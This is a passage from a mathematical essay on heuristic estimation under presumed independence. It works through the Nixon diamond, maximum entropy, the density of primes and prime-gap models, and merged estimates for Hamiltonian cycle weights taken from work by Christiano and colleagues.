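The simplest way to get a single number is to presume that one of the two facts is irrelevant. If party has no bearing on pacifism among Quakers, the probability that Nixon is a pacifist is 0.9. If religion has no bearing on pacifism among Republicans, it is 0.2. A default like Grosof's for the carmaker Neptune, that being a Triton has no bearing on breakdowns, supports both presumptions equally. They cannot both be true, and each corresponds to one of the two extensions of the logical version.

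A better approach uses both figures. It is easiest to work in odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, so that 0.9 becomes 9 and 0.2 becomes 1/4. Start with the odds that a random member of the population is a pacifist, which come from the base rate. Learning that the person is a Quaker multiplies these odds by some factor, and for the result to be 9, the factor must be 9 divided by the base-rate odds. Learning that the person is a Republican likewise has a factor of 1/4 divided by the base-rate odds. Now presume that membership of the two groups is independent among pacifists and also independent among non-pacifists. Bayes' theorem then lets us multiply by both factors:

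odds for a Quaker Republican = (odds for a Quaker × odds for a Republican) / base-rate odds

With a base rate of 30%, the base-rate odds are 3/7, and the formula gives combined odds of 9 × 1/4 × 7/3 = 5.25, or a probability of 0.84. With a base rate of 50%, the combined odds are 2.25 and the probability is 0.69. The result doesn't depend on the order in which the figures arrive. A formula of the same form can merge two arguments about cycles in a graph.

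The base rate of pacifism determines whether belonging to a group is evidence for or against being a pacifist. Bacchus and colleagues consider Morgan, a Republican banker, where 20% of Republicans and 20% of bankers are pacifists. Kyburg's strength rule gives a probability of 0.2, since the two percentages agree. The odds formula also gives 0.2 if the base rate is 20%, because neither fact then changes the probability. If the base rate is 50%, both facts count against Morgan's being a pacifist, and the probability falls to 0.06. If it is 5%, both groups are more pacifist than the general population, and the probability rises to 0.54.

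Knowing the base rate is still not enough, because the formula depends on where we presume independence. We have no more reason to expect a connection between the two groups in the population as a whole than among pacifists or among non-pacifists. But unless one of the groups has the same share of pacifists as the population, independence cannot hold in all three places. If the groups are small enough, it can hold in any two, and each pair gives a different estimate for Nixon:

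| Membership presumed independent among | Base rate 20% | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacifists and non-pacifists | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| pacifists and the whole population | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| non-pacifists and the whole population | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The first row treats pacifists and non-pacifists alike, and it always produces a number between 0 and 1. The second can produce a probability above 1. If 80% of each group and 50% of the population were pacifists, it would give 1.28. But these advantages don't show that the first row is right about Nixon. A pacifist who joins a mostly non-pacifist party may be an unusual pacifist in other ways, including religion, and then the presumption behind the first row is false too.

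### Maximum entropy

Christiano and colleagues write that it is unclear how to generalize their default guess to cases where we have partial information about how two quantities are related. A well-known general rule for such cases is maximum entropy. The rule is to choose, from all the probability distributions that fit what we know, the one with the highest entropy, on the grounds that it adds the least further information. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p log p, summed over all the possibilities, and it is greatest when every possibility is equally likely.

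There are eight possibilities, since a person may or may not be a Quaker, a Republican and a pacifist. If 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists, maximizing entropy gives a probability of 0.69 that a Quaker Republican is a pacifist. The resulting distribution makes the two memberships independent among pacifists and among non-pacifists, so it matches the first row of the table. It also implies that about half of the population are pacifists and about a third are Quakers, although neither figure was specified. Adding the constraints that 30% of people are pacifists and that both groups are small raises the probability to roughly 0.84.

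Bacchus and colleagues justify such answers with their random-worlds method, which counts the possible worlds that fit the known facts and treats each as equally likely. Suppose there are 1,000 Quakers and 1,000 Republicans, and only Nixon is both. If he is a pacifist, 899 of the other 999 Quakers are too, and if he is not, 900 of them are. There are nine times as many ways to choose 899 out of 999 as to choose 900. The same count for the Republicans gives a ratio of 1/4. Worlds in which Nixon is a pacifist therefore outnumber the others by 9 to 4, which again gives 0.69. More generally, when all the facts concern properties of individuals, nearly all the worlds that fit them lie close to the distribution with the highest entropy.

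Maximum entropy often leads to independence, but it is a different rule from the presumption of independence. If 10% of animals are birds and 20% of birds are black, presuming that color is independent of being a bird implies that 20% of all animals are black. Maximum entropy gives 47%, because it assigns the other 90% of animals an even chance of being black.

The same method can handle default rules, if "Quakers are typically pacifists" means that nearly 100% of them are. Suppose one Quaker in 1,000 is not a pacifist, and one Republican in 10 is. With a base rate of 50%, the odds formula gives a probability of 0.99 that Nixon is a pacifist. If we swap the two exception rates, it gives 0.01. As both rates shrink towards zero, the answer can approach any value, depending on how fast each one shrinks. Bacchus and colleagues connect this with the multiple extensions of default logic, and argue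 that both cases lack information about how strong each default is. If the two defaults are equally strong, the answer is 1/2.

Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl (1990), in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, studied the case where every default rule has the same strength. They require each rule to hold with probability at least 1 − ε, find the distribution with the highest entropy, and let ε approach zero. In the limit, each rule has a whole-number penalty, and a situation becomes less likely as the total penalty of the rules it violates increases. A conclusion follows if the lowest total penalty among situations where it is true is smaller than the lowest among situations where it is false.

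An example has four rules: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. Breaking either of the first two carries a penalty of 1. A penguin that obeys the penguin rules is a flightless bird, so it breaks "birds fly" and has a penalty of at least 1. The penalty for breaking either penguin rule must be one more than that minimum, so it is 2. A flightless penguin can therefore have a penalty of 1, while a flying one has at least 2, so penguins don't fly. A penguin without wings would also break "birds have wings", so penguins have wings. The preference for the narrower class, which Reiter and Criscuolo had to write in by hand, follows from the rules themselves.

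For Nixon, though, the two possibilities each have a penalty of 1, so the method reaches no conclusion. It also cannot properly handle the Yale shooting problem, because it doesn't give causal rules priority over others. Bacchus and colleagues report that their related method solves that problem if someone represents the causal information appropriately, which is the same kind of outside help that the earlier repairs needed.

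### Dependence on language

The main objection to maximum entropy is that its answer depends on the vocabulary. Halpern and Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, consider an object about which we know nothing. If the only word in the language is "colorful," maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colorful. If the language has "red," "blue" and "green," and "colorful" means at least one of these, the probability is 7/8, because seven of the eight possible combinations of the three colors include at least one.

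The estimate for Nixon changes in the same way. Suppose we divide non-pacifists into those who support only defensive wars and those who also support other wars. This adds no information about Nixon, but the count of possible worlds now starts from three positions on war instead of two, so the implied base rate for pacifism drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The probability that Nixon is a pacifist rises from 0.69 to 0.82. Dividing the pacifists into two kinds instead would lower it to 0.53. If we knew the actual base rate, the estimate would no longer depend on how we divide the positions, but the original problem does not give one.

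Halpern and Koller prove that avoiding the problem altogether is too restrictive, because any procedure that ignores irrelevant information and gives the same answers in every representation can draw essentially no conclusions beyond what follows by logic. Giving the same answers in every representation is incompatible even with a simple default that two statements are unrelated when we know nothing about either.

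A weather forecast illustrates why. Let the chance of rain be 90% on Saturday and 80% on Sunday. If we presume that the two days are independent, the chance of rain on both is 72%. We could instead presume that Saturday's weather is independent of whether the weather changes overnight. To match the 80% for Sunday, the chance of no change must then be 87.5%, and the chance of rain on both days is about 79%.

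Defenders of these methods reply that a choice of language carries information. People have words for the distinctions that matter to them, and machine learning researchers have long accepted that no system can learn from examples without some bias about which distinctions to draw. Bacchus and colleagues add that many answers do not depend on the language. If half of birds fly, the probability that Tweety the bird flies is 1/2 whether the basic terms are "bird" and "flies" or "bird" and "flying bird." The probability that Opus, an unknown individual, is a bird does change, from 1/2 to 2/3, but we had no real information about that to begin with. Halpern and Koller take a middle position, with a method that presumes independence by default and gives the same answers under a limited class of changes in vocabulary.

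This is a reasonable defence of maximum entropy for everyday subjects, where the vocabulary reflects experience. It is less help with Nixon, because the probability that he is a pacifist changes with the vocabulary. The odds formula gives a compromise unless one percentage is 0% and the other is 100%. But the percentages don't determine which compromise is right. That also depends on the base rate and on which groups we presume to be unrelated, and a survey of Quaker Republicans could show any of the estimates to be wrong. The defence is weaker still in mathematics, where two definitions can be provably equivalent and equally natural, so the choice between them carries no information about the answer.

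## Prime numbers: equivalent definitions, different estimates

A whole number x above 1 is prime if no smaller prime divides it. Equivalently, x is prime if no prime up to √x divides it, because a composite number has at least two prime factors and they can't both be larger than √x. Under the presumption of independence, however, the second definition gives an estimate for the density of primes that is twice as large as the first.

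A prime p divides one number in every p. If divisibility by different primes is independent, the probability that no prime up to some cutoff z divides x is the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p up to z. Mertens' theorem states that for large z this product is close to e^−γ/ln z, or about 0.56/ln z, where γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577). The estimate is therefore 0.56/ln x with a cutoff of x and 1.12/ln x with a cutoff of √x, since ln √x is half of ln x. The true density of primes near x is 1/ln x. Near one million, the two estimates are 4.1% and 8.1%, and the true density is 7.2%.

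Any cutoff between √x and x also defines the primes correctly, so the presumption of independence supports every value from 0.56/ln x to 1.12/ln x. Averaging the two ends gives 0.84/ln x, which is 16% too low. The √x estimate is only 12% too high, so averaging is less accurate here than using the √x estimate alone.

Hardy and Littlewood noticed this problem in 1923, as Banks, Ford and Tao (2019) point out in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*. They thought the factor of two was enough to discredit the argument, and did not try to choose between the cutoffs. They wrote that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics."

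### Where independence fails

Divisibility by one small prime is nearly independent of divisibility by another. *Chance in the Primes*, by Snell, Peterson and colleagues, gives the example of the numbers from 1 to 12, of which half are even, a third are multiples of 3, and a sixth are both, exactly as independence requires. Among the numbers from 1 to 13, independence would make the share that are multiples of both 24/169, but the true share is 26/169. The two differ because the pattern of multiples of 2 and 3 repeats every 6 numbers, and 13 is not a multiple of 6. Over a long range this hardly matters. But the pattern for all the primes up to 1,000 repeats only after a stretch whose length is a number with more than 400 digits, so the numbers up to a million are a tiny and unrepresentative part of it.

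If a number just below a million has no prime factor up to 1,000, it is prime, and no other prime below a million divides it. The estimate with cutoff x assumes independence, so it wrongly gives each of the remaining 78,330 primes a small chance of dividing the number. Together these chances halve the estimate.

The √x estimate fails less obviously. About 12% of the numbers near a million have no prime factor up to 100, and the independence assumption predicts this share well. Each of these numbers is either a prime or a product of two primes above 100, since a product of three would exceed a million. Under independence, the primes between 100 and 1,000 would eliminate a third of them, leaving 8.1% of all numbers near a million, but they actually eliminate about 40%, leaving 7.2%.

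Most of the discrepancy comes from the larger primes in this range. If p is a prime just under 1,000, a multiple of p near a million is p times some number m near 1,000. The multiple has no prime factor smaller than p only if m is prime, and about 14% of the numbers near 1,000 are prime. If divisibility by different primes were independent, only about 8% of the multiples of p would have no smaller prime factor, so assuming independence underestimates how many numbers p eliminates.

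Unlike with the two rules about Nixon, we have a reason to choose between these two estimates. Checking primes above √x is redundant, so we can reject the estimate with cutoff x and keep the other. But the √x estimate is still wrong, and no choice of definition repairs it in a principled way. George Pólya suggested a cutoff of x raised to the power 0.56, which gives 1/ln x. For a million, this means checking primes up to about 2,300. Nothing in the definition of a prime suggests 2,300, and the checks above 1,000 eliminate nothing. They lower the estimate by the right amount, but we would need to know the right answer to choose them.

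### A recurrence that gives the right density

Christiano and colleagues also start from the product over all primes below x, but they obtain 1/ln x by solving a recurrence for the density instead of inserting the actual primes.

Let ρ(x) be the estimated density of primes near x. The product gains a factor of (1 − 1/x) when x is prime and otherwise stays the same. If we don't know which numbers are prime and treat x as prime with probability ρ(x), each step lowers ρ by ρ²/x on average. So 1/ρ grows by about 1/x at each step. Summing these increments gives ln x plus a constant, so ρ approaches 1/ln x as x grows.

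The recurrence corrects its own errors. If ρ is too low, it predicts too few primes, so fewer factors enter the product and ρ falls more slowly until it is no longer too low. Inserting the actual primes removes this correction. Their density is 1/ln x regardless of the product's value, so the constant factor of 0.56 from the small primes remains. The recurrence also gives 1/ln x with a cutoff of √x, so its estimate does not depend on the choice of definition.

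This is encouraging for a heuristic estimator, since a better argument removes the conflict. But the recurrence works only because it ignores which numbers are prime. If someone gave the estimator an accurate list of the primes below x, and it put them into the product, its estimate would fall from the correct value to little more than half of it.

In 1958 the philosopher David Hawkins invented a random process that is a good test of the recurrence. It starts with 2 as the first "random prime" and discards each larger number with probability 1/2. The next remaining number, say 3, becomes a random prime, and the process discards each larger remaining number with probability 1/3, and so on. Snell and colleagues report that Hawkins' random primes have density 1/ln x with probability one. Their simulation produced 149 random primes below 1,000. The formula x/ln x gives 145, and there are 168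 actual primes.

The recurrence correctly describes Hawkins' process because the eliminations there are independent. Divisibility by actual primes is not independent, and the recurrence doesn't explain why the primes should have the same density as the numbers that survive Hawkins' process. Mathematicians know the densities match because they have proved the prime number theorem by other means.

### Random models and prime gaps

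Most heuristic work on primes ignores divisibility and takes the density 1/ln x as given. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed treating the primes as a random set that contains each number n with probability 1/ln n, independently of all the others. The model is simple enough that he could prove results about it and then conjecture that they also hold for the primes.

Cramér's model does badly on patterns that depend on small divisors. For example, it predicts that three consecutive numbers will all be prime infinitely often. Its failure on short intervals is less expected. In the model, an interval of length y starting at x contains close to y/ln x members, provided y is much larger than ln² x. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this is false for the primes. For any power A above 1, there are intervals of length (ln x)^A, arbitrarily far along the number line, that contain too many primes by at least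 a fixed percentage, and others that contain too few. These intervals are rare. Atle Selberg showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, almost all intervals much longer than ln² x contain about the expected number. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, notes that Cramér's own work in 1920 had already shown the model to be imperfect.

Heuristics for the largest gap between consecutive primes up to x also disagree. Cramér's model gives a gap of about ln² x. Andrew Granville modified the model to exclude every number with a prime factor below roughly ln x, and raised the probability for the remaining numbers to keep the overall density at 1/ln n. The modified model gives a largest gap of at least about 1.12 ln² x.

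The 1.12 arises for the same reason as in the √x estimate. Let Q be the product of all the primes up to about ln x, and consider an interval of length y, about ln² x, that starts at a multiple of Q. The number m places into the interval has a small prime factor exactly when m does, so the possible primes in the interval correspond to values of m up to y with no prime factor up to about √y. These are essentially the primes up to y, and there are about y/ln y of them. An average interval has 1.12 times as many possible primes, because the independence assumption is accurate when we average over all starting points. Intervals that start at multiples of Q have fewer possible primes than average, so they can have longer gaps.

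Banks and colleagues propose a third model that is closer to actual divisibility. For each prime p, they choose a remainder at random and remove every number that leaves that remainder when divided by p. Whether n survives depends only on the primes up to about n^0.56. They choose this cutoff, which is Pólya's, because it gives the correct density.

| Model | How it decides whether to include n | Largest gap up to x |
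|---|---|---|
| Cramér | at random, with probability 1/ln n | about ln² x |
| Granville | excludes n if it has a small prime factor, otherwise decides at random | at least about 1.12 ln² x |
| Banks, Ford and Tao | removes n if it leaves the chosen remainder for any prime up to about n^0.56 | at least about 1.12 ln² x |

For the last two models, the exact size of the gap depends on an unsolved problem about how few numbers can survive in an interval. Banks and colleagues conjecture that the primes behave like their model. If a widely held guess about the unsolved problem is right, the largest gap is about 1.12 ln² x. But if certain functions used to study primes have exceptional zeros, the largest gap would sometimes exceed any fixed multiple of ln² x. Most experts believe these zeros don't exist, but nobody has proved it.

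Known prime gaps do not settle the matter. The largest known gap below 10¹⁸, relative to ln² x, is 1,132 and follows the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. For numbers of this size, Cramér's formula gives 1,230 and Granville's constant gives 1,381. Cadwell's formula, (ln x)(ln x − ln ln x), gives 1,105 and fits the known gaps well, but for very large x it agrees with Cramér's.

On these figures, Cramér's constant looks better than Granville's. But Snell and colleagues also simulated a hundred million of Cramér's random primes and found that the record gaps fit his formula less well than the gaps between actual primes do, even though the formula has been proved for the random primes. Gaps of the size we can compute are therefore weak evidence about the limit. Granville identified a correlation that Cramér's model leaves out, which is a better reason to prefer Granville's constant than the computed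 gaps are to prefer Cramér's.

### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

Hardy and Littlewood's 1923 paper contains two individually plausible conjectures. One, now called the prime k-tuples conjecture, generalizes the twin prime estimate to other patterns, such as n, n+2 and n+6. Some patterns can't recur because one member is always divisible by a particular prime. Under the conjecture, all other patterns of primes occur infinitely often, each with a frequency that depends on its remainders modulo each prime.

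The other conjecture is that no stretch of n consecutive numbers contains more primes than the stretch from 2 to n+1. Scientific American's *2 Plausible Things That Cannot Both Be True* supports the idea that primes are most crowded at the start by noting that there are 25 primes below 100 but only 168 below 1,000.

Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that at least one of the conjectures is false. *On the incompatibility of two conjectures concerning primes* (Richards, 1974) discusses this result. For some long intervals, one can choose a pattern of numbers that avoids at least one remainder modulo every prime, yet has more members than there are primes in the initial interval of the same length. If the k-tuples conjecture is true, infinitely many copies of this pattern consist entirely of primes, and each is a counterexample to the other conjecture.

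According to Myerson, a mathematician answering a question online, the consensus is that the k-tuples conjecture is true and the other is false, although nobody has disproved the latter. This preference is reasonable because the k-tuples conjecture accounts for the known effects of small primes and makes numerical predictions that can be tested. It predicts 1,870,559,867 twin prime pairs below 10¹², and the actual number is 1,870,585,220. The twin prime formula can also be derived in two different ways, though neither is rigorous. The American Mathematical Society column *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* describes Hardy and Littlewood's original derivation, which used the circle method, and a simpler probabilistic one that Lord Cherwell suggested after the Second World War.

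The rival conjecture is mainly an extrapolation from the observed thinning of the primes. But it concerns the most crowded interval of each length, and the average density is weak evidence about such extremes. Maier's theorem and the prime gaps illustrate the same weakness in Cramér's model, which is more reliable for typical intervals than for exceptional ones.

### Tao's two heuristics

Terence Tao described this practice in 2012 with two rules, which Christiano and colleagues quote. His basic heuristic is the presumption of independence. His advanced heuristic, for cases where there is an obvious correlation but no reason to suspect others, is to treat the events as independent given whatever causes that correlation.

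Suppose we want the probability that a random number is divisible by both 4 and 6. The basic heuristic treats these events as independent and gives 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24. But they are correlated, because every multiple of 4 or 6 is even. Half of even numbers are multiples of 4 and a third are multiples of 6, so the advanced heuristic gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 among even numbers, or 1/12 among all numbers, which is correct. Granville's model of the primes similarly accounts for small divisors before presuming independence.

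The advanced heuristic resembles the specificity principle, since we switch from the frequencies among all numbers to those among the narrower class of even numbers. Just as specificity does not settle the Nixon case, the advanced heuristic gives no rule for choosing when two known correlations support different ways of dividing up the cases.

It does not help much with the √x estimate either. Divisibility by 4 and by 6 are correlated because both require a factor of 2, and we can condition on that. The primes between 100 and 1,000 share no such factor. Divisibility by one is related to divisibility by the others because a number must equal the product of its prime factors, which constrains all of them at once. We can work out the consequences, as we did for the 40% above, but that calculation required knowing how common primes are.

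### The cubic case of Fermat's last theorem

The equation a³ + b³ = c³ is the clearest example of a new argument overturning a heuristic estimate. For a given a, there are a³ whole numbers from a³ + 1 to 2a³. Exactly a of these numbers have the form a³ + b³ with b between 1 and a, and about 0.26a of the a³ numbers are cubes. If these properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for this a is about 0.26/a. Summing over a gives roughly 1.2 more expected solutions each time the range of a grows a hundredfold. The total grows without limit, so the initial estimate of the probability that a solution exists is 1.

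The identity that undermines this estimate is that if a³ + b³ = c³, then the cubes of

a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹ and −a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹

add up to the cube of 3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶). The new numbers are roughly the ninth powers of the old ones, so a solution with numbers around 100 would produce another with numbers around 10¹⁸. Solutions at different sizes are therefore not independent.

The identity alone would not justify an estimate of zero, since it is equally compatible with infinitely many solutions and with none. That estimate also requires the result that all large solutions arise this way. Once a search has found no small solutions, this result amounts to a proof that there are none. The case is therefore less worrying for a heuristic estimator than the size of the revision suggests. There is no need to weigh the identity against the original argument, because the full analysis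 shows that the original argument relied on a false assumption. It is harder to say what the estimate should be when only the identity is known.

### Rules and judgment

Some of this practice could be written down as rules. When Christiano and colleagues sampled unsolved problems in number theory, they judged that Cramér's model justified about 30% of the conjectures and the kind of argument used for Fermat's equation about 6%. Together, these make up roughly half of the conjectures for which they thought they could find a convincing heuristic argument. The rest need arguments devised for the particular problem. Even Cramér's model has no exact rule for when to use it. Mathematicians usually trust it only for "global" questions, and they decide informally which questions those are.

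If anyone could add a proven fact about the primes to Cramér's model and then treat the primes as a random set for which that fact is true, judgment would play a smaller role, but Christiano and colleagues observe that this would allow arbitrary conclusions. For example, the statement "either most numbers between one and two million belong to the set, or the set is exactly the set of primes" is true of the primes because its second half is true. A random set has probability zero of matching the primes exactly, but a tiny positive probability of containing most numbers between one and two million. If we keep only the random sets for which the statement is true, we therefore conclude with probability 1 that most of those numbers are prime, when only about 7% are.

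The statement is as contrived as the class made up of Eric and all the jaundiced patients without hepatitis. Mathematicians would ignore it and condition on facts such as "every prime after 2 is odd," but Tao's heuristics depend on what counts as an obvious correlation and do not define the difference between the two kinds of statement. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) argues that such probabilistic judgments are essential to the search for proofs, and that understanding how mathematicians make them would be useful in practice.

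Mathematicians can also count twin primes up to 10¹² and drop a heuristic that gets the number wrong. A heuristic estimator is not meant to rely on this check, because Christiano and colleagues want estimates that follow from the structure of a problem, which they distinguish from generalizing from experiments. Without the prime number theorem or a table of primes, an estimator could still reject the cutoff of x in favor of √x, because the reason is simple arithmetic, but it would have much more trouble discovering that 1.12/ln x is also wrong.

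## Hamiltonian cycles: two estimates with opposite signs

The two estimates for the density of primes disagreed because one included redundant checks, which was a reason to drop it. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues describe a conflict that gives no such reason to drop either argument. The two arguments are about the same quantity, are equally good, and contain no mistakes, but they can disagree even about whether the quantity is positive or negative.

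A directed graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by arrows (edges). Each edge has a weight, which can be any number, and an absent edge counts as having weight 0. A Hamiltonian cycle follows the arrows through every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Its weight is the product of the weights of its edges, and the problem is to estimate the total weight of all the Hamiltonian cycles. For example, if the vertices are cities and an edge has weight 1 when there is a direct flight and 0 otherwise, the total is the number of round trips that visit every city once.

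A graph with three vertices is small enough to work through in full:

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | – | 3 | −2 |
| From 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| From 3 | 2 | 1 | – |

It has two Hamiltonian cycles. The cycle 1→2→3→1 has weight 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, and 1→3→2→1 has weight −2 × 1 × 1 = −2, so the total is 4.

With n vertices there are (n−1)! possible cycles, since we can start at vertex 1 and visit the others in any order. Listing them soon becomes impractical, as 20 vertices already give about 10¹⁷ cycles. There is probably no good shortcut, because even deciding whether any cycle has a nonzero weight is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. When some weights are negative, finding the sign of the total is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

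### Three estimates

The simplest estimate uses only the average weight W of all n(n−1) possible edges. If we pick n edges at random, independently of one another, the expected product of their weights is Wⁿ. The naive estimate assumes that the cycles have this weight on average:

S₀ = (n−1)! × Wⁿ

It assumes that, for randomly chosen edges, the product of the weights is unrelated to whether the edges form a Hamiltonian cycle. In the small graph, the six weights sum to 6, so W is 1 and S₀ is 2.

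This presumption ignores that a Hamiltonian cycle leaves each vertex exactly once. If every edge out of some vertex has weight 0, every cycle has weight 0 too, but S₀ may still be large. We get a better estimate by picking one outgoing edge at random from each vertex. The expected product of their weights is the average weight of the edges out of vertex 1, times the average for vertex 2, and so on. Multiplying this by (n−1)! gives S_out. We still presume that the product of the weights is unrelated to whether the edges form a cycle, but now only for sets with one edge out of each vertex. In the small graph the outgoing averages are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so S_out is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. Christiano and colleagues report that S_out is more accurate than S₀ on small random graphs.

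A Hamiltonian cycle also enters each vertex exactly once, so the same reasoning applied to incoming edges gives a third estimate, S_in. The incoming averages in the small graph are 1.5, 2 and −0.5. Their product is −1.5, so S_in is 2 × (−1.5) = −3.

S_out and S_in therefore have opposite signs. We cannot choose between them by specificity, because sets with one edge out of each vertex and sets with one edge into each vertex are overlapping classes, like Quakers and Republicans, and neither contains the other. Reversing every arrow in a graph turns each cycle into a cycle of the same weight, so the total does not change, but S_out and S_in swap values. Any general rule that preferred outgoing edges would therefore give different answers for a graph and its reversal.

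### The merged estimate

Christiano and colleagues combine the two arguments by presuming independence again. They first assume that all the weights are positive, and imagine drawing n edges with replacement, each with probability proportional to its weight. The chance of drawing a given Hamiltonian cycle is then proportional to the cycle's weight, so the total weight of the Hamiltonian cycles is a known constant times the probability that the drawn edges form one.

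To form a Hamiltonian cycle, the draws must include exactly one edge out of each vertex and exactly one edge into each vertex. We can calculate the probability of either event exactly. Compared with a graph in which every edge has the average weight W, the actual weights multiply the probability of the first event by S_out/S₀ and the probability of the second by S_in/S₀. The probability of both events together is hard to calculate, so we presume that they are independent and multiply the two factors. We also presume that the weights do not affect whether edges that satisfy both conditions form one cycle or several smaller loops. Applying the two factors to the naive estimate gives

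S_in+out = S₀ × (S_out/S₀) × (S_in/S₀) = S_in × S_out / S₀

This has the same form as the odds formula for Nixon, with S₀ in place of the base rate. It is symmetric in the two arguments, so their order makes no difference.

The formula printed in the paper mistakenly includes an extra factor of (n−1)!. If every edge has weight 1, each of the (n−1)! cycles has weight 1, so the total is (n−1)!. All three estimates give this value, and so does S_in × S_out / S₀. With four vertices, the total is 6, but the printed formula gives 36.

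The merger works well when the two arguments use different information. Suppose that each vertex has an outgoing factor and an incoming factor, and that an edge's weight is the outgoing factor of the vertex it leaves times the incoming factor of the vertex it enters. There are 20 vertices, and each factor is 1 for half of them and 2 for the other half, with all four combinations equally common. Every Hamiltonian cycle uses each factor once, so every cycle has weight 2²⁰ and the true total is easy to calculate. S₀ is about 10.5 times the true total. S_out accounts for the variation in the outgoing factors but averages over the incoming ones, and it is 3.2 times the true total. S_in does the reverse and has the same error. The merged estimate accounts for both and is within 1% of the true total.

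### Negative weights

The merger relies on drawing edges with probabilities proportional to their weights, and a probability can't be negative. Using the formula anyway can give absurd results. If S_out and S_in were both −3 and S₀ were 2, the formula would give 4.5, although both arguments indicate a negative total.

Christiano and colleagues therefore estimate the total weight of the positive cycles and the total size of the negative ones separately, merge each pair of estimates, and subtract the negative result from the positive one. Each original estimate is its positive part minus its negative part, and recalculating it without the minus signs gives the sum of the two parts, so we can solve for both. For the small graph, S_out is 1.5 with the minus signs and 7.5 without them, so its positive part is 4.5 and its negative part is 3.

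| | S₀ | S_out | S_in | Merged | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cycles | 5.63 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.40 | 6 |
| Negative cycles | 3.63 | 3 | 6 | 4.96 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 1.5 | −3 | −2.56 | 4 |

Merging the two arguments gives a single estimate of about −2.6, but it has the wrong sign and is further from the true value than S₀. For the positive cycles, S_out and S_in are both lower than S₀. The merger counts each reduction separately, so its estimate is lower than both.

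A graph with three vertices is too small to test the method's accuracy. The estimates replace an average over cycles with an average over random sets of edges, and this graph has only two cycles, so a single unusual weight can decide the result. The estimates can also be inaccurate for larger graphs. Christiano and colleagues warn that the relative error can be especially large when the positive and negative parts nearly cancel. They expected this, since a method that reliably found the sign of the total would solve a #P-hard problem.

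### When both arguments report the same fact

Even with positive weights, the merged estimate sometimes fails. Christiano and colleagues found that it was better than S_in or S_out alone for many kinds of random graph, but much worse than even S₀ when the weights were heavy-tailed, meaning that a few edges have most of the weight.

A graph with four vertices shows how this happens. Let the edge from 1 to 2 have weight 25 and the other eleven edges have weight 1. Two of the six Hamiltonian cycles use the heavy edge, so the total is 2 × 25 + 4 × 1 = 54. S_out and S_in are both exactly 54. The average weight is 3, so S₀ is 6 × 3⁴ = 486, which is nine times too large. Merging the two exact estimates therefore gives 54 × 54 / 486 = 6, a ninth of the true total.

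S₀ is too large here because it includes selections that pick the heavy edge several times, which no cycle can do. S_out removes these repeats because picking an edge twice means leaving the same vertex twice, and S_in removes them because it also means entering the same vertex twice. The merger multiplies both factors, so it makes the same correction twice. The two events are strongly correlated in the random draws because drawing any edge twice rules out both.

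Christiano and colleagues correct for this by presuming that the two events are independent only given that no edge is drawn twice. This is Tao's advanced heuristic, which conditions on whatever causes a known correlation. Either event implies that there were no repeats, so conditioning on "no repeats" divides each of their probabilities by the probability of no repeats, P(unique). The estimated probability of both events is therefore

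P(unique) × [P(out)/P(unique)] × [P(in)/P(unique)] = P(out) × P(in) / P(unique)

The correction divides the merged estimate by P(unique). One sentence in the paper describes multiplying by it instead, but that contradicts the paper's derivation and would reduce the estimate of 6 to about 0.4.

Dividing the merged estimate by the probability of drawing no repeats also needs an adjustment. When all the weights are equal, the merged estimate is already exact, even though four draws from twelve edges include a repeat 43% of the time. The correction should therefore depend on how much less likely a draw without repeats is than it would be with equal weights. In the graph with the heavy edge, the probability of no repeats is 6.4%, compared with 57% for equal weights. The second is exactly 9 times the first, and multiplying the merged estimate of 6 by 9 gives the true total, 54. Dividing 6 by 6.4%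 would give 94.

P(unique) is hard to calculate for a large graph, so the paper estimates it with another presumption of independence. If an edge has a share p of the total weight, the probability that it appears at most once in n draws is (1−p)ⁿ + np(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹. We multiply these probabilities as if the edges were independent, which is not quite true, because an edge that appears rarely leaves more draws for the others. In the example, this approximation gives 8.4% instead of 6.4%, and using it for the equal-weights case as well gives a corrected total of 45 instead of 54. Christiano and colleagues report that the corrected estimate is typically much better than S_in or S_out, and they would replace this approximation if someone found a better argument.

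### The same presumption in contingency tables

Statisticians have long used a similar merger to count contingency tables, which are grids of whole numbers with given row and column totals, such as a survey's results by age and region. I. J. Good introduced it in 1950, according to *On the number of contingency tables and the independence heuristic* (Lyu and Pak, 2020). Among all grids with the right grand total, it is easy to count those with the right row totals and those with the right column totals, but hard to count those with both. Good's heuristic assumes that the two properties are independent, so it multiplies the number of grids with the right row totals by the number with the right column totals and divides by the number of all the grids, which is again S_in × S_out / S₀.

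*Asymptotic estimates for the number of contingency tables* (2007) proves that this estimate can be far too low. It starts with a table whose row totals are not all equal and whose column totals are not all equal, and builds a larger table from a k × k grid of copies. The true number of tables with the new totals exceeds the estimate by a factor that grows like γ^(k²), for some γ greater than 1. Since the grid contains k² copies, this factor grows exponentially with the number of entries in the table.

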